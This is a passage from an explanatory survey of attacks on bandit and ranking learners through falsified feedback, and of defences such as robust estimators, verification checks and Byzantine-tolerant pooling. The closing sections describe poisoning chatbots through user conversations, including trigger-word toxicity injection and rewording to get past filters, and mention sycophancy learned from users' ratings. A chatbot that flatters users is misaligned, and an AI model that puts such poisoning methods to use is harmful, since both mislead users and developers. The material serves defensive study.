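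When a user clicks on the noodle bar, the site records a failure for the pizzeria, a success for the noodle bar and nothing for the café, which the user never reached. A false click on the café adds a success for the café and a failure for each of the two restaurants above it. If a user clicks on the pizzeria and someone deletes the click, the site records failures for all three restaurants, although the user looked only at the pizzeria.

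Now suppose that the café's owner runs bots that make up 10% of searches and always click on the café. Its recorded click rate almost doubles, from 20% to 39%, because only 35% of honest users get as far as third place, so the bots supply about a quarter of the records there. The noodle bar's rate falls to 25%, and the site moves the café up to second place. More honest users see the café there, which lowers its rate to 35%, but the noodle bar's rate recovers only to 30%. If a sushi bar that attracts 25% of users is waiting for a place on the list, the café keeps it out, and the site loses a click in about 1.8% of honest searches.

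### Steering a ranked list

Suppose an adversary wants one target item on every list of m items. The learner still has to fill the other m − 1 places, so an adversary who deletes the clicks on every other item has to keep deleting them forever. This problem doesn't arise with single arms. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, therefore let the adversary pick m − 1 companion items at random, leave their feedback alone, and make only the remaining items look worse. The learner soon shows the target and its companions in nearly every round, and the adversary rarely has to intervene.

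In the cascade model, a user who doesn't click on an item moves on to the next one. An adversary who deletes a click on an unwanted item therefore moves the click to the target or a companion further down the list, if there is one. Against a version of UCB for ranked lists, the attack uses a total amount of false feedback of order log T. The same holds in the position-based model, in which users look at each position with a fixed probability and may click on several results.

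The guarantee for the cascade model is weak for long lists, because the bound on the number of rounds without the target is inversely proportional to the product of the m − 1 highest attraction rates, where m is the length of the list. If these rates are all 50% on a list of ten, and the adversary pushes the unwanted items 0.1 below the rest, the bound for a million rounds is more than eight million for each unwanted item.

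Zuo and colleagues report experiments only for the position-based model, with 100,000 rounds and either simulated items or 100 films from MovieLens. An attack that deleted clicks on everything but the target failed, even though the amount of false feedback it used grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The attack with companions succeeded, and it needed 40% to 50% less false feedback than one that deleted every click on an unwanted item. Zuo and colleagues also describe an attack that works without knowledge of the ranking algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) does too, and leaves the design of robust rankers to future research.

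### Rankings that tolerate false clicks

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two such rankers as the first for the cascade model, although Golrezaei and colleagues had published two algorithms for rankings with fake users in 2021. The 2025 rankers use a stricter rule for dropping items. An item is ruled out for the k-th place once k other items are clearly better, so the café is ruled out for first place once one restaurant is clearly better, and for third place once three are.

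The rest of the design comes from Lykouris and colleagues. CascadeRKC, for a known corruption budget, runs a fast and a slow copy, and CascadeRAC, for an unknown one, runs about log T copies. The bounds inherit the weakness of those methods, because corruption multiplies the other terms. Apart from logarithms, the regret of both is of the order of

m × K × C × (sum over items outside the best list of 1/Δ),

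where K is the number of items and Δ is the difference between an item's attraction rate and that of the weakest item on the best list.

The table shows regret under two kinds of attack on simulated items and on MovieLens data. The adversary deleted clicks on everything except the least attractive item in a tenth of the rounds, either at regular intervals or all at the start. CascadeUCB1 has no defence, and RBA is a ranking algorithm for rewards that follow no fixed pattern.

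| Data and timing of the attack | CascadeRKC | CascadeRAC | CascadeUCB1 | RBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, at intervals | 2,499 | 4,930 | 23,290 | 31,318 |
| Simulated, at the start | 68,876 | 72,468 | 134,457 | 81,415 |
| MovieLens, at intervals | 4,246 | 51,246 | 208,507 | 89,039 |
| MovieLens, at the start | 24,327 | 66,342 | 114,811 | 92,246 |

The simulation had 500 items, lists of five and a million rounds. Random lists would have lost about 205,000 clicks, so the early attack still made the robust algorithms lose a third as many. The slow copy's contribution is also unclear, because CascadeRKC uses it with probability 1/C, and with C near 100,000 it would have run in only about ten of the million rounds. The robust algorithms also did better on Yelp data and on search logs from Yandex.

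### A robust average for clicks

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, aim for a bound in which corruption only adds to the regret. Their algorithm, M²UCB-V, is a form of UCB that replaces each item's average with a "calibrated mean of medians". To calculate it, the learner

1. divides the item's records at random into small blocks of odd size;
2. takes the median of each block, which is 1 if more than half of its records are clicks and 0 otherwise;
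3. averages the medians;
4. converts this average back into a click rate.

Suppose the true rate is 30% and each block has five records. Clicks are in the majority in only 16% of blocks, so the average of the medians is about 0.16. The learner calculates which click rate would produce 0.16 and gets 30%. The margin of error depends on the estimated rate and is narrower for rates near 0 or 1. Since C is unknown, M²UCB-V runs copies that assume budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that do clearly worse than the others. The published regret bound is of the order of

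KC + K log T / Δ,

where Δ is now the smallest gap. Without corruption, this matches the best possible order when the gaps are similar.

However, the medians don't seem to protect against false clicks. A median resists a few extreme values, but a false click has the same value as a genuine one, 1. Suppose an item has 300 clicks in 1,000 records and an adversary turns 100 of the non-clicks into clicks. Clicks are then the majority in about 32% of the random blocks, which step 4 converts into a rate of 40%, the same as the ordinary average. The proof shows that most records in every block are genuine, but these include both clicks and non-clicks, so one false record can still change the median.

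M²UCB-V nevertheless did well in simulations. Ghaffari and colleagues used 529 restaurants that Yelp lists for "pizza in Philadelphia", 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from the music site LastFM. They derived click rates from the ratings, used lists of ten items, and inverted all observed feedback in up to 25% of 40,000 rounds, starting with the first. When feedback was false in 5% or more of the rounds, M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens. On LastFM, it had the lowest regret with up to 15% false rounds, and CascadeRAC was slightly better from 20%. In a representative set of tests, M²UCB-V's regret was 92% lower than CascadeRAC's and 97% lower than that of a similar UCB algorithm that uses ordinary averages.

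These tests can't have used the algorithm exactly as published, because the published version starts with 10KC rounds of exploration, which would be more than ten million for the restaurants with 5% false rounds. The lead may therefore come from the choice of constants or the shortened exploration rather than from the medians.

Both papers let the adversary see the list before falsifying the clicks, but their bounds for an unknown C can't hold against such an adversary. This is because ranking with one item per list is an ordinary bandit problem, to which Wang and colleagues' impossibility result applies. At best, the bounds hold against weak adversaries, such as bots that follow a fixed plan.

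Neither team tested its algorithms on a live recommender. Both generated clicks with the cascade model, so the experiments don't show how the algorithms perform when real users skip around the page or click on several items.

### When users only say which option they prefer

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses two arms in each round and observes only which one the user prefers. The adversary can flip this preference label, and C is the number of flipped labels. Regret usually includes how far each chosen arm falls short of the best arm, so it stops growing only when both are as good as the best.

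Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil introduced this kind of corruption in 2021. Their weak adversary sees how every possible comparison in the round would turn out and flips some results before the learner picks a pair. Di, He and Gu (2024) report in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* that the resulting bound has a corruption term of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. Saha and Gaillard reduced this term to C in 2022.

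A strong adversary needs to flip few comparison results to steer a standard learner. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attack RUCB in *Dueling Bandit*. RUCB is a version of UCB that keeps a win rate and a margin of error for every pair of arms. An arm remains a candidate for the best as long as it could plausibly win at least half of its comparisons with every other arm. Whenever RUCB compares the adversary's target arm with a rival, the adversary tosses a coin biased towards the target and flips the result if it disagrees with the coin. The adversary leaves all other comparisons unchanged and doesn't need to know the true win rates.

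The number of flips is of order K log T for K arms and T rounds. Suppose there are ten arms and half a million rounds, and the coin favours the target 95% of the time. With the settings in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, each rival stops being a candidate after about 92 comparisons with the target, so about 830 comparisons are enough to rule out all nine rivals, with a total failure probability below 10%. The number of comparisons is inversely proportional to the square of the target's lead over 50%, so if the coin favours the target only 60% of the time, the adversary has to interfere in about 20 times as many.

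As a defence, Lyu and colleagues add an allowance to each margin. If the adversary can flip at most C labels and the learner has compared a pair N times, the allowance in round t is

α × C × √(log t) / (K² × N),

where α is a constant that the operator chooses. The stated regret is of the order of K² log T + C√(log T). But an adversary can aim all C flips at one pair and shift its win rate by C/N. For ten arms and α = 0.6, the value in the experiments, the allowance after half a million rounds is only about 2% of that. The proof therefore applies only after e^(K⁴/α²) rounds, a number with about 12,000 digits. In the simulations, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but the guarantee says nothing about runs of any realistic length.

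### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB ("robust contextual dueling bandits"), has a guarantee that is useful at realistic lengths. Like CW-OFUL, it assumes that an arm's reward is a weighted sum of d features. The probability that a user prefers arm a to arm b is

σ(reward of a − reward of b),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the usual logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an arm that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

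In each round, the learner

1. estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for those that make the recorded labels most probable, with each label counted according to its weight;
2. chooses the pair with the highest value of both predicted rewards + β × u, where u is its uncertainty about the difference between the two;
3. observes the label, which a strong adversary may have flipped;
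4. stores the label with the weight min(1, α/u).

The weights use CW-OFUL's formula, applied to the difference between the two arms' features. If a film site has often compared thrillers with comedies, its first comparison of a thriller with a recorded opera therefore counts for less than another comparison of a thriller with a comedy.

With α of order √d/C, apart from a factor that depends on the preference curve, the regret is of the order of

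(d√T + dC) / κ,

ignoring logarithms. Here κ is the slope of the preference curve where it is flattest. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every curve. As with CW-OFUL, the operator has to set a limit on C and can use √T if C is unknown.

Where the curve is flat, a few flipped comparisons can look like a large change in reward. Suppose arm a wins 50% of its comparisons with b, and an adversary turns wins into losses in 1% of all comparisons. The win rate falls to 49%, which lowers a's estimated lead by 0.04. If a wins 99% instead, the same number of flips lowers its win rate to 98% and its estimated lead from 4.6 to 3.9, a drop more than 17 times as large.

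For the logistic curve, 1/κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is 9.5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and 405 if they lie between −3 and 3. In the second case, with ten features and a million rounds, the bound is about four million even without corruption. A second version, RCDB-S, therefore uses the slope at each comparison instead of the lowest slope over the whole range. Good arms have similar rewards, so once the learner has found them, it mostly makes comparisons where the curve is steep. This removes κ from the term with √T, but κ remains in the corruption term because a strong adversary can wait for a comparison on a flat part of the curve.

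The bound for RCDB-S also has a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds T but contains 1/κ². For ten features, a million rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, RCDB-S lowers the bound without corruption from about 95,000 to about 20,000. For rewards between −3 and 3, the extra term alone is about 150 million, and RCDB-S has the better bound only after more than a billion rounds.

### Labels that arrive late

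A customer may not compare two meals until hours after ordering them. By then they also have information that was unavailable when the learner chose the pair, such as whether the food arrived hot. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends RCDB to handle both the delay and the later information. The learner predicts the later information from what is available beforehand, and it calculates each pair's weight as soon as it chooses the pair. The weight depends on an uncertainty calculated from all earlier pairs, including those whose labels are still missing. An adversary therefore can't change the weights by delaying labels.

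If the learner can predict the later information well enough, the regret is of the order of

d × (√T + C + D),

where D measures the delay. For random delays, D is the average delay, which is roughly the number of labels missing at any time. If an adversary chooses the delays, D is the square root of their total. To keep n labels missing at once, the adversary needs a total delay of about n²/2, because the oldest label has then been missing for n rounds, the next for n − 1, and so on.

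With ten features, a million rounds and labels that arrive 100 rounds late on average, random delays add about 1,000 to the regret bound, while an adversary who concentrates the same total delay can add 100,000. The operator doesn't need to know which kind of delay is present, but has to set α to √d/(C + D), which requires limits on both C and D. In simulations with ten arms and only 25 flipped labels, the algorithm had lower regret than RCDB and three learners without a defence.

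### Choosing between two chatbot replies

Some chatbots occasionally show two replies to the same message and ask the user to pick one. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a contextual dueling bandit. The message is the context, the two replies are the arms and the user's choice is the label. The learner is the language model and any reward model that predicts which replies people will prefer.

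If a company learns from its customers' comparisons, both replies have to be good because the customers read them, so regret is the right measure. If it pays annotators to compare replies, a bad reply does no harm as long as the comparison is informative. The company then wants to find the best model with as few labels as possible, and an algorithm with low regret may not be the best choice.

The usual version of this model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that each reply has a single hidden score and that the logistic curve turns the difference between two scores into a probability. It can fail when users disagree. Suppose one third of users rank brief replies first, friendly ones second and thorough ones last. Another third prefer friendly, then thorough, then brief, and the rest prefer thorough, then brief, then friendly. Brief replies then beat friendly ones,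 friendly ones beat thorough ones and thorough ones beat brief ones, each in two thirds of comparisons. No set of scores can produce this cycle. Liu, Chen and colleagues also assume that there is a best reply, meaning one that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other reply, but no reply does so here.

The model also draws each message from a fixed distribution. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the previous reply, so the assumption fits single questions better than long exchanges. The scores measure what users prefer, so sincere users who reward flattery are still a problem.

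Liu, Chen and colleagues assume honest labels. RCDB's guarantee would apply to a chatbot only if the scores were a weighted sum of known features and the operator had a limit on the number of flipped labels. The learner would also have to search all pairs of possible replies. Even a shortlist of 1,000 replies contains about 500,000 pairs, and a language model can produce far more replies than anyone could list.

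A malicious user sees both replies before choosing, which makes them a strong adversary for that comparison. Because they also write the message, they can ask about a subject that few others raise, where the learner has little honest feedback. RCDB's weights limit the damage but also reduce the influence of honest users with unusual requests. Oh advises operators to calibrate such defences carefully, so that they don't filter out a legitimate minority's feedback as an attack.

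## Checking feedback and sharing it among several learners

The defences described so far use whatever feedback arrives and give some of it less weight. An operator can also spend money to get feedback that nobody has falsified. For example, a shop can phone a buyer to confirm a review, and a website can collect some reactions over a secure connection. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds such checks to the bandit model. In any round, the learner may verify the feedback and observe the exact clean reward of its chosen arm. In all other rounds, a strong adversary may replace the reward with any value from 0 to 1. The adversary's corruption budget is unlimited, so a learner without checks would have no defence.

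### How many checks are enough

The simplest algorithm that Rangi and colleagues propose, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), verifies every reaction while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with enough confidence, it shows only that arm and ignores all further feedback. False feedback does harm only by distorting a learner's estimates, and Secure-ETC bases its estimates only on verified reactions. It makes on the order of log T / Δ² checks for each inferior arm, and its regret is of the same order as UCB's without an attacker, however much feedback the adversary falsifies.

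Suppose the news site expects a million visitors and explores with active arm elimination. It drops headline B after about 2,760 verified showings of each headline. By then it has made about 5,530 checks and lost about 550 clicks. Without checks, an adversary who deletes about 610 clicks can make UCB lose almost 200,000 clicks. If a click earns €0.05, the checks prevent a loss of nearly €10,000. At €0.50 each, the checks cost about €2,760, so they are worth paying for if the chance of such an attack is above about 28%.

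With only 100,000 visitors, checking would cost more than it saves at these prices. The site would still need about 4,600 checks, for €2,300, but an attacker could make it lose at most 20,000 clicks, worth €1,000. Checking is also less worthwhile when the click rates are closer together. If B's click rate were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the site would need four times as many checks to prevent a loss half as large.

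No learner can keep its regret at order log T if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T. The adversary can replace every unverified reward with 0, so only the checks provide information, and a learner needs on the order of log T observations to rule out an inferior arm. Rangi and colleagues also show that steering UCB takes corruption of at least order log T when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As T grows, the corruption needed for the attack and the number of checks needed for the defence therefore increase at about the same rate.

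Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the end. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, mixes exploration with exploitation, but its constants are much larger. For the two headlines and a million visitors, Secure-UCB would have to check more than 400,000 reactions to headline A alone.

Some checks reveal only whether a record is false. Rangi and colleagues leave this case to future research. The learner can still correct a false click record by reversing it, but it could not recover the real value of a false star rating. Discarding false ratings could make matters worse, because if an adversary falsified only a restaurant's good ratings, only the bad ones would remain.

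### A fixed number of checks

A site may have to decide in advance how many checks it can afford. With B checks spread over K arms, it can't reliably detect gaps much smaller than √(K/B). If the adversary makes all other feedback useless, the learner may therefore lose about that much in every round, and the total is of the order of

T × √(K/B).

With 10,000 checks, two headlines and a million visitors, this is about 14,000 clicks. If each check counts as much as a lost click, Rangi and colleagues prove that the checks and regret together are at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. This doesn't contradict the result for Secure-ETC, which keeps checking for as long as the gap requires.

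The adversary may have a limited budget as well. For a weak adversary, Rangi and colleagues propose Secure-BARBAR, which is BARBAR with the checks at the start. Afterwards, the learner compares each arm's average in an epoch with its verified average. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, it uses the nearest plausible value instead. With 5,000 checks, a verified average is within about 0.02 of the true click rate with 95% probability, so later lies can't move the estimate far. Corruption then adds regret of the order of

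K × min(C, T × √(K/B)),

apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, the checks improve the guarantee only if C is above about 14,000. Against a strong adversary, a similar method works if the operator knows C. Nobody had found one for an unknown C when the paper appeared.

### Learners that pool their feedback

A recommender may run as several regional copies that learn from each other's users. Ten copies of the news site, each with 100,000 visitors, lose up to 4,600 clicks in total if they run UCB separately, but up to 550 if they pool their feedback, because they then learn as fast as one site with a million visitors.

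Pooling also spreads false feedback. In *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that an adversary can steer all the learners by falsifying the feedback of just one. The corruption needed is of order K log T, regardless of the number of learners. This result assumes that the adversary can change a reward by any amount, which is impossible with clicks. Deleting every click on headline A at one of ten equally busy copies lowers A's pooled click rate only from 0.5 to 0.45, so A still beats B. Steering can also be harder when some copies don't offer the target arm. Those copies keep showing its rivals and sharing honest feedback on them, so the adversary may need corruption proportional to T.

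Robust learners can pool feedback without multiplying the damage. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers regional copies of a recommender whose merchants post fake ratings. The adversary is weak, and the learners don't know the total corruption C. If all L copies offer the same products, corruption adds regret of order C for the whole team, compared with LC for the earlier method of Liu, Li and Li. If the products differ, the term is C × L / L_min, where L_min is the number of copies that offer the least widely available product. With ten copies, 1,000 false ratings and a product that only two copies offer, the term is 5,000.

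### What the copies send each other

Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, argues that the effect of a fixed corruption budget depends on what N learners share:

- If they send every observation and each learner adds it to its own records, corruption adds regret of order NC.
- If they send only running totals for each arm and all use the same combined totals, it adds order C.
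- If they send only the name of the arm they recommend, it also adds order C, but the learners coordinate less well when feedback is honest.

With ten copies and 1,000 false reactions, the learners lose 10,000 clicks using raw observations and 1,000 using totals. Shi explains that the learners use each false reaction once in each of ten sets of records, but only once in the combined total.

The factor N seems to come from this way of counting. A learner with all the observations can add them up to get the same totals. Each false reaction appears once in its records, among the honest ones from all ten copies, so it moves its average no further than it would move the combined average. Shi's algorithm nevertheless allows for NC units of corruption in its margins of error, which makes it explore longer than necessary. This may be why regret rose roughly in proportion to N in the simulations with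 raw observations. The proof that the factor is unavoidable also has a gap, because its adversary may use up to NC/8 units of corruption, which exceeds C with more than eight learners.

Sharing verified feedback has a clearer benefit. In Shi's model, a learner can recommend an arm and attach a certificate, which is a range for the arm's average reward calculated only from the team's verified observations. Once the bottom of one arm's range is above the top of every other arm's range, all learners switch to that arm permanently. The team needs on the order of K log(NT) / Δ² checks in total, and the method works even if all unverified feedback is false.

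At the prices above, checking cost more than it could save for a site with 100,000 visitors. Ten copies of that site that share their checks need about 5,530 checks in total, instead of 4,600 each, so together they pay €2,760 to avoid a loss of up to €10,000. But they should make these checks at the start, because Shi's regret bound assumes that the learners do as well before the switch as they would with honest feedback. An attacker could prevent this if the checks took a long time.

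### Learners that report falsely

In all these cases, the learners pass on the feedback they observed, even if somebody has falsified it. A learner controlled by an intruder, called a Byzantine agent, may also send false reports to the others. It can choose any arm, invent observations and send each neighbour a different report. It has no corruption budget, so the models limit the number of Byzantine agents instead. They count only the regret of honest learners.

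An honest learner can test what it hears on its own users. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), learners recommend arms to each other and block anyone whose recommendation turns out badly. An agent that builds up trust with good advice before it lies gains little in the long run. With n honest learners and m malicious ones, each honest learner's regret is of the order of

(m + K/n) × log T / Δ.

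With 100 arms, ten honest learners and two malicious ones, the first factor is 12, compared with 100 for a learner on its own. The figure of 12 assumes that every agent can contact every other agent. If the learners form a chain in which each communicates only with its neighbours, the same kind of algorithm can fail for an extremely long time. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) gives a modified version that works on any connected network. With this version, only malicious agents directly connected to a learner affect that learner's regret in the long run.

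DeMABAR, an algorithm by Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, handles both false rewards and Byzantine agents. Like BARBAT, it divides time into epochs of fixed length and keeps showing every arm occasionally. After each epoch,

1. every learner sends its neighbours its total reward and planned number of showings for each arm;
2. each learner sets aside reports based on too few showings, unless that would leave too few reports;
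3. it sorts the remaining averages for each arm and drops equally many from the top and the bottom;
4. it uses the mean of the rest to plan the next epoch.

The operator sets α, the largest share of a learner's neighbours that may be dishonest, which must be below one half. Suppose a learner receives ten reports on headline A. Eight are honest, range from 0.47 to 0.53 and average 0.50. The other two are false reports of 0, which pull the plain average down to 0.40. With α = 0.2, the learner drops the two lowest and the two highest reports, and the remaining six average 0.49. The dishonest neighbours could keep their reports from being dropped by reporting 0.48, but they would then do little harm, because any false report that is kept falls between honest ones.

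If at most a share α of the reports is false, the regret of each honest learner is of the order of

K log² T / ((1 − 2α) × v × Δ),

apart from a factor that depends only on the gap. Here Δ is the smallest gap and v is the smallest number of learners, including itself, from which any learner gets reports. The corruption budget does not appear. Even a strong adversary can't cause regret in proportion to T, because every learner has enough honest neighbours. With ten reports, (1 − 2α) × v is 6 for α = 0.2 but only 1 for α = 0.45, so the benefit of cooperation disappears as α approaches one half.

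If false rewards affect more than a share α of the neighbours, they add regret of order C / ((1 − 2α) × v). There is no guarantee if more than a share α of the neighbours are Byzantine agents. Learners that may face Byzantine agents should also listen only to direct neighbours, because a Byzantine agent could alter messages it forwards.

An earlier method, from *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), does better than learning separately if each learner has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine agents. According to Hu and colleagues, it improves regret only by a constant factor, and its learners send messages in every round. In DeMABAR, the number of messages each learner sends grows only with log T.

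Hu and colleagues tested DeMABAR over 50,000 rounds with 10 or 20 arms. When an adversary falsified rewards at all ten learners, or used about four times the budget on three of them, DeMABAR had the lowest regret. The earlier Byzantine-resilient method had almost linear regret. The description of the attack can't be quite right, because it says the adversary changes rewards of exactly 1 to 0. The rewards are normally distributed with averages below 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so they would practically never be 1.

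In the test with two Byzantine agents, learners that ran a version of Tsallis-INF without communicating did about as well as DeMABAR. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to show the advantage of cooperation. The low noise may also explain this, since a learner that can measure an arm's average almost exactly in one try gains little from its neighbours' data.

DeMABAR also assumes that each arm's average reward is the same for every learner. If headline A has a click rate of 0.5 in nine regions and 0.2 in the tenth, trimming removes the honest reports from the tenth region, and the copy there learns to show a headline its readers dislike. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) studies a related problem in which participants have different costs. In the worst case, Byzantine agents in this setting cause errors that never disappear, and regret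 grows in proportion to time.

### If the checks are wrong

Both Shi and Rangi et al. assume that a check always reveals the exact clean reward and that the adversary can't tamper with it. Random mistakes in checking are a minor problem. If the checkers record the wrong reaction 10% of the time, the measured gap between the headlines shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, and the site needs about 8,600 checks instead of 5,530.

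Unrepresentative checks are worse, because adding more of them can make the site more confident in the wrong headline. A paid panel, for example, may like headlines that ordinary visitors ignore. Which reactions the site checks also matters. In Shi's model, the learner decides whether to verify a reaction before it sees the result. A site that checked only recorded clicks would never discover that someone had deleted other clicks.

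A corrupt checker could do as much damage as the original attack. If Secure-ETC explores with active arm elimination, about 130 false verdicts at the start are enough to make it settle on headline B permanently. The operator can allow for a small number of false verdicts by widening the margins of error, as Lykouris and colleagues do. Allowing for 100 false verdicts raises the number of checks from 5,530 to about 9,100.

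DeMABAR doesn't need a trusted checker, but it relies on most of each learner's neighbours being honest. If regional copies of a recommender all run the same software, an intruder who can take over one may be able to take over the rest.

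## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Chatbots learn from their users in three main ways. Some imitate users, treating each message as an example of how a person would reply. Others learn from ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. A chatbot can also show two replies and learn from which one the user chooses, as in a dueling bandit problem. A textbook bandit algorithm updates after every reaction, but chatbot developers usually collect reactions for a while, then train a new version of the model on them to replace the old one.

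OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released five major updates within about a year. For each update, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. Before launching a new version, OpenAI also lets a small number of users try it and looks at their ratings and their choices between two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another deployed chatbot, whose developers trained it to earn more "Love" reactions.

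The programming tool Cursor comes closer to continuous learning. Its developers turn users' interactions with its coding assistant, Composer, into rewards and release a new version of the assistant every five hours. For the model that suggests code as the user types, they need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. Both models still learn in batches, but the shorter cycles leave much less time to inspect the feedback or test a new version.

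### Copying what users say

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users got it to post offensive messages. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. PCWorld reported that Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, but that many people believed users told Tay to "repeat after me" and it then added the phrase to its vocabulary. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning from it, so Tay is weak evidence about learning from false feedback, although people often cite it as the standard example.

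*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) tested such attacks in the laboratory on two chatbots, a small language model trained on everyday English dialogues and a 400-million-parameter version of Meta's BlenderBot. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, while an automated attacker joined some conversations and wrote abusive messages. The team then trained each chatbot on 60,000 messages from its conversation partners. The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic after this training, for an attacker that used a chatbot built to write insults that fit the conversation.

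| Conversations with abuse | Small model, polite message | Small model, toxic message | BlenderBot, polite message | BlenderBot, toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 37.8 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 60.5 | 7.6 | 40.1 |

At 1%, polite users would hardly notice the attack, but rude users would get many more toxic replies. BlenderBot was less affected, perhaps because Meta had trained it on dialogues chosen for qualities such as empathy.

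An attacker can also link the abuse to a particular word. With abuse in 10% of conversations, the small model gave a toxic reply to 75% of polite messages that contained the word, but to only 1.3% of other polite messages. BlenderBot gave a toxic reply to only 6% of polite messages with the word when the insults varied, but to 71% when they were more repetitive. A test on ordinary messages would miss most of this damage.

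Filters worked well until the attacker adapted to them. When 30% of conversations contained abuse, the small model gave toxic replies to 60.5% of toxic messages. A filter that removed toxic messages from the training data cut this to 5.9%, but the figure rose to 36.7% when the attacker reworded the abuse to get past such filters. Adding a filter on the chatbot's own replies lowered it to 18.2%. The conversations were all simulated, and Weeks and colleagues did not model individual users, so the results don't show how many accounts an attacker would need or whether a developer could spot those accounts by their behaviour.

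### Judging users as well as messages

Someone who gives false feedback once will often do it again, so a developer can learn more from a user's whole record than from a single message. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using a benchmark called SafetyMix. The learner, a program that has to recognise unsafe messages, trains on 200 messages that users have labelled safe or unsafe, about ten per user. In the main experiment, half the users are "trolls" who give the wrong label 80% of the time.

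The filters start by dividing the data into several parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and compare its predictions with the users' labels. They can then

- remove each message whose label disagrees with the prediction;
- remove all messages from any user whose labels disagree too often;
- remove the worst users entirely and then the suspicious messages of the others.

A user's record can distinguish trolls from honest users better than a single label can. Suppose the model's predictions are wrong 20% of the time, independently for each message. If the developer removes every label that disagrees with the model's prediction, they lose 20% of the honest labels and catch 80% of the false ones. If they instead remove users with at least five disagreements in ten messages, they lose only about 3% of honest users and catch about 94% of the trolls.

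The table shows error rates on clean test data, with safe and unsafe messages counted equally. In "subtle abuse", trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all as safe.

| Filter | Honest users only | Trolls with false labels | Trolls with subtle abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Single messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
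| Users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users helped only when combined with judging messages. On its own, it did worse than the message filter because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls had given, a loss that matters when there are only 200 messages. A softer method, which scores each message by a weighted average of its own credibility and that of the user's other messages, reduced the error to 15%.

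When the abuse was subtle, every filter in the table made the error worse than using no filter. The honest data contained few similar messages with correct labels, so the models had little to compare the false labels with. An attacker who knows about the filters would presumably choose subtle abuse.

In August 2022, Meta also began collecting real feedback by putting its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website where adults in the United States could talk to it and rate its replies. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of participants had adversarial conversations, which the team identified by the share of messages that a safety filter flagged.

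Even hostile users sometimes gave honest ratings. In ordinary conversations, paid annotators judged 92% of the replies that users liked to be good, compared with 85% of unrated replies. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. Thumbs-down ratings were much less reliable, even from ordinary users. When users called a reply nonsensical, annotators still judged it good 53% of the time. Most of these users were probably giving their real opinion. People disagree about what makes a good reply, and in this data set those disagreements caused more conflicting labels than sabotage did.

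The team used the feedback to train a reward model, which predicts whether a reply is good. Trained on 94,428 user ratings, the model was 80.7% accurate. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with its predictions raised accuracy only to 82.0%, a far smaller gain than in SafetyMix, where half of the users were trolls. Training on 22,928 labels from paid annotators instead gave 88.8%, and using both sources gave 89.2%. The test favours the paid labels, because other paid annotators supplied its correct answers.

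For the new chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, the reward model labelled the replies from the deployment as good or bad. Over three rounds of training, the chatbot learned to prefer good replies and avoid bad ones. Annotators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In a public test of 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its replies and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3.

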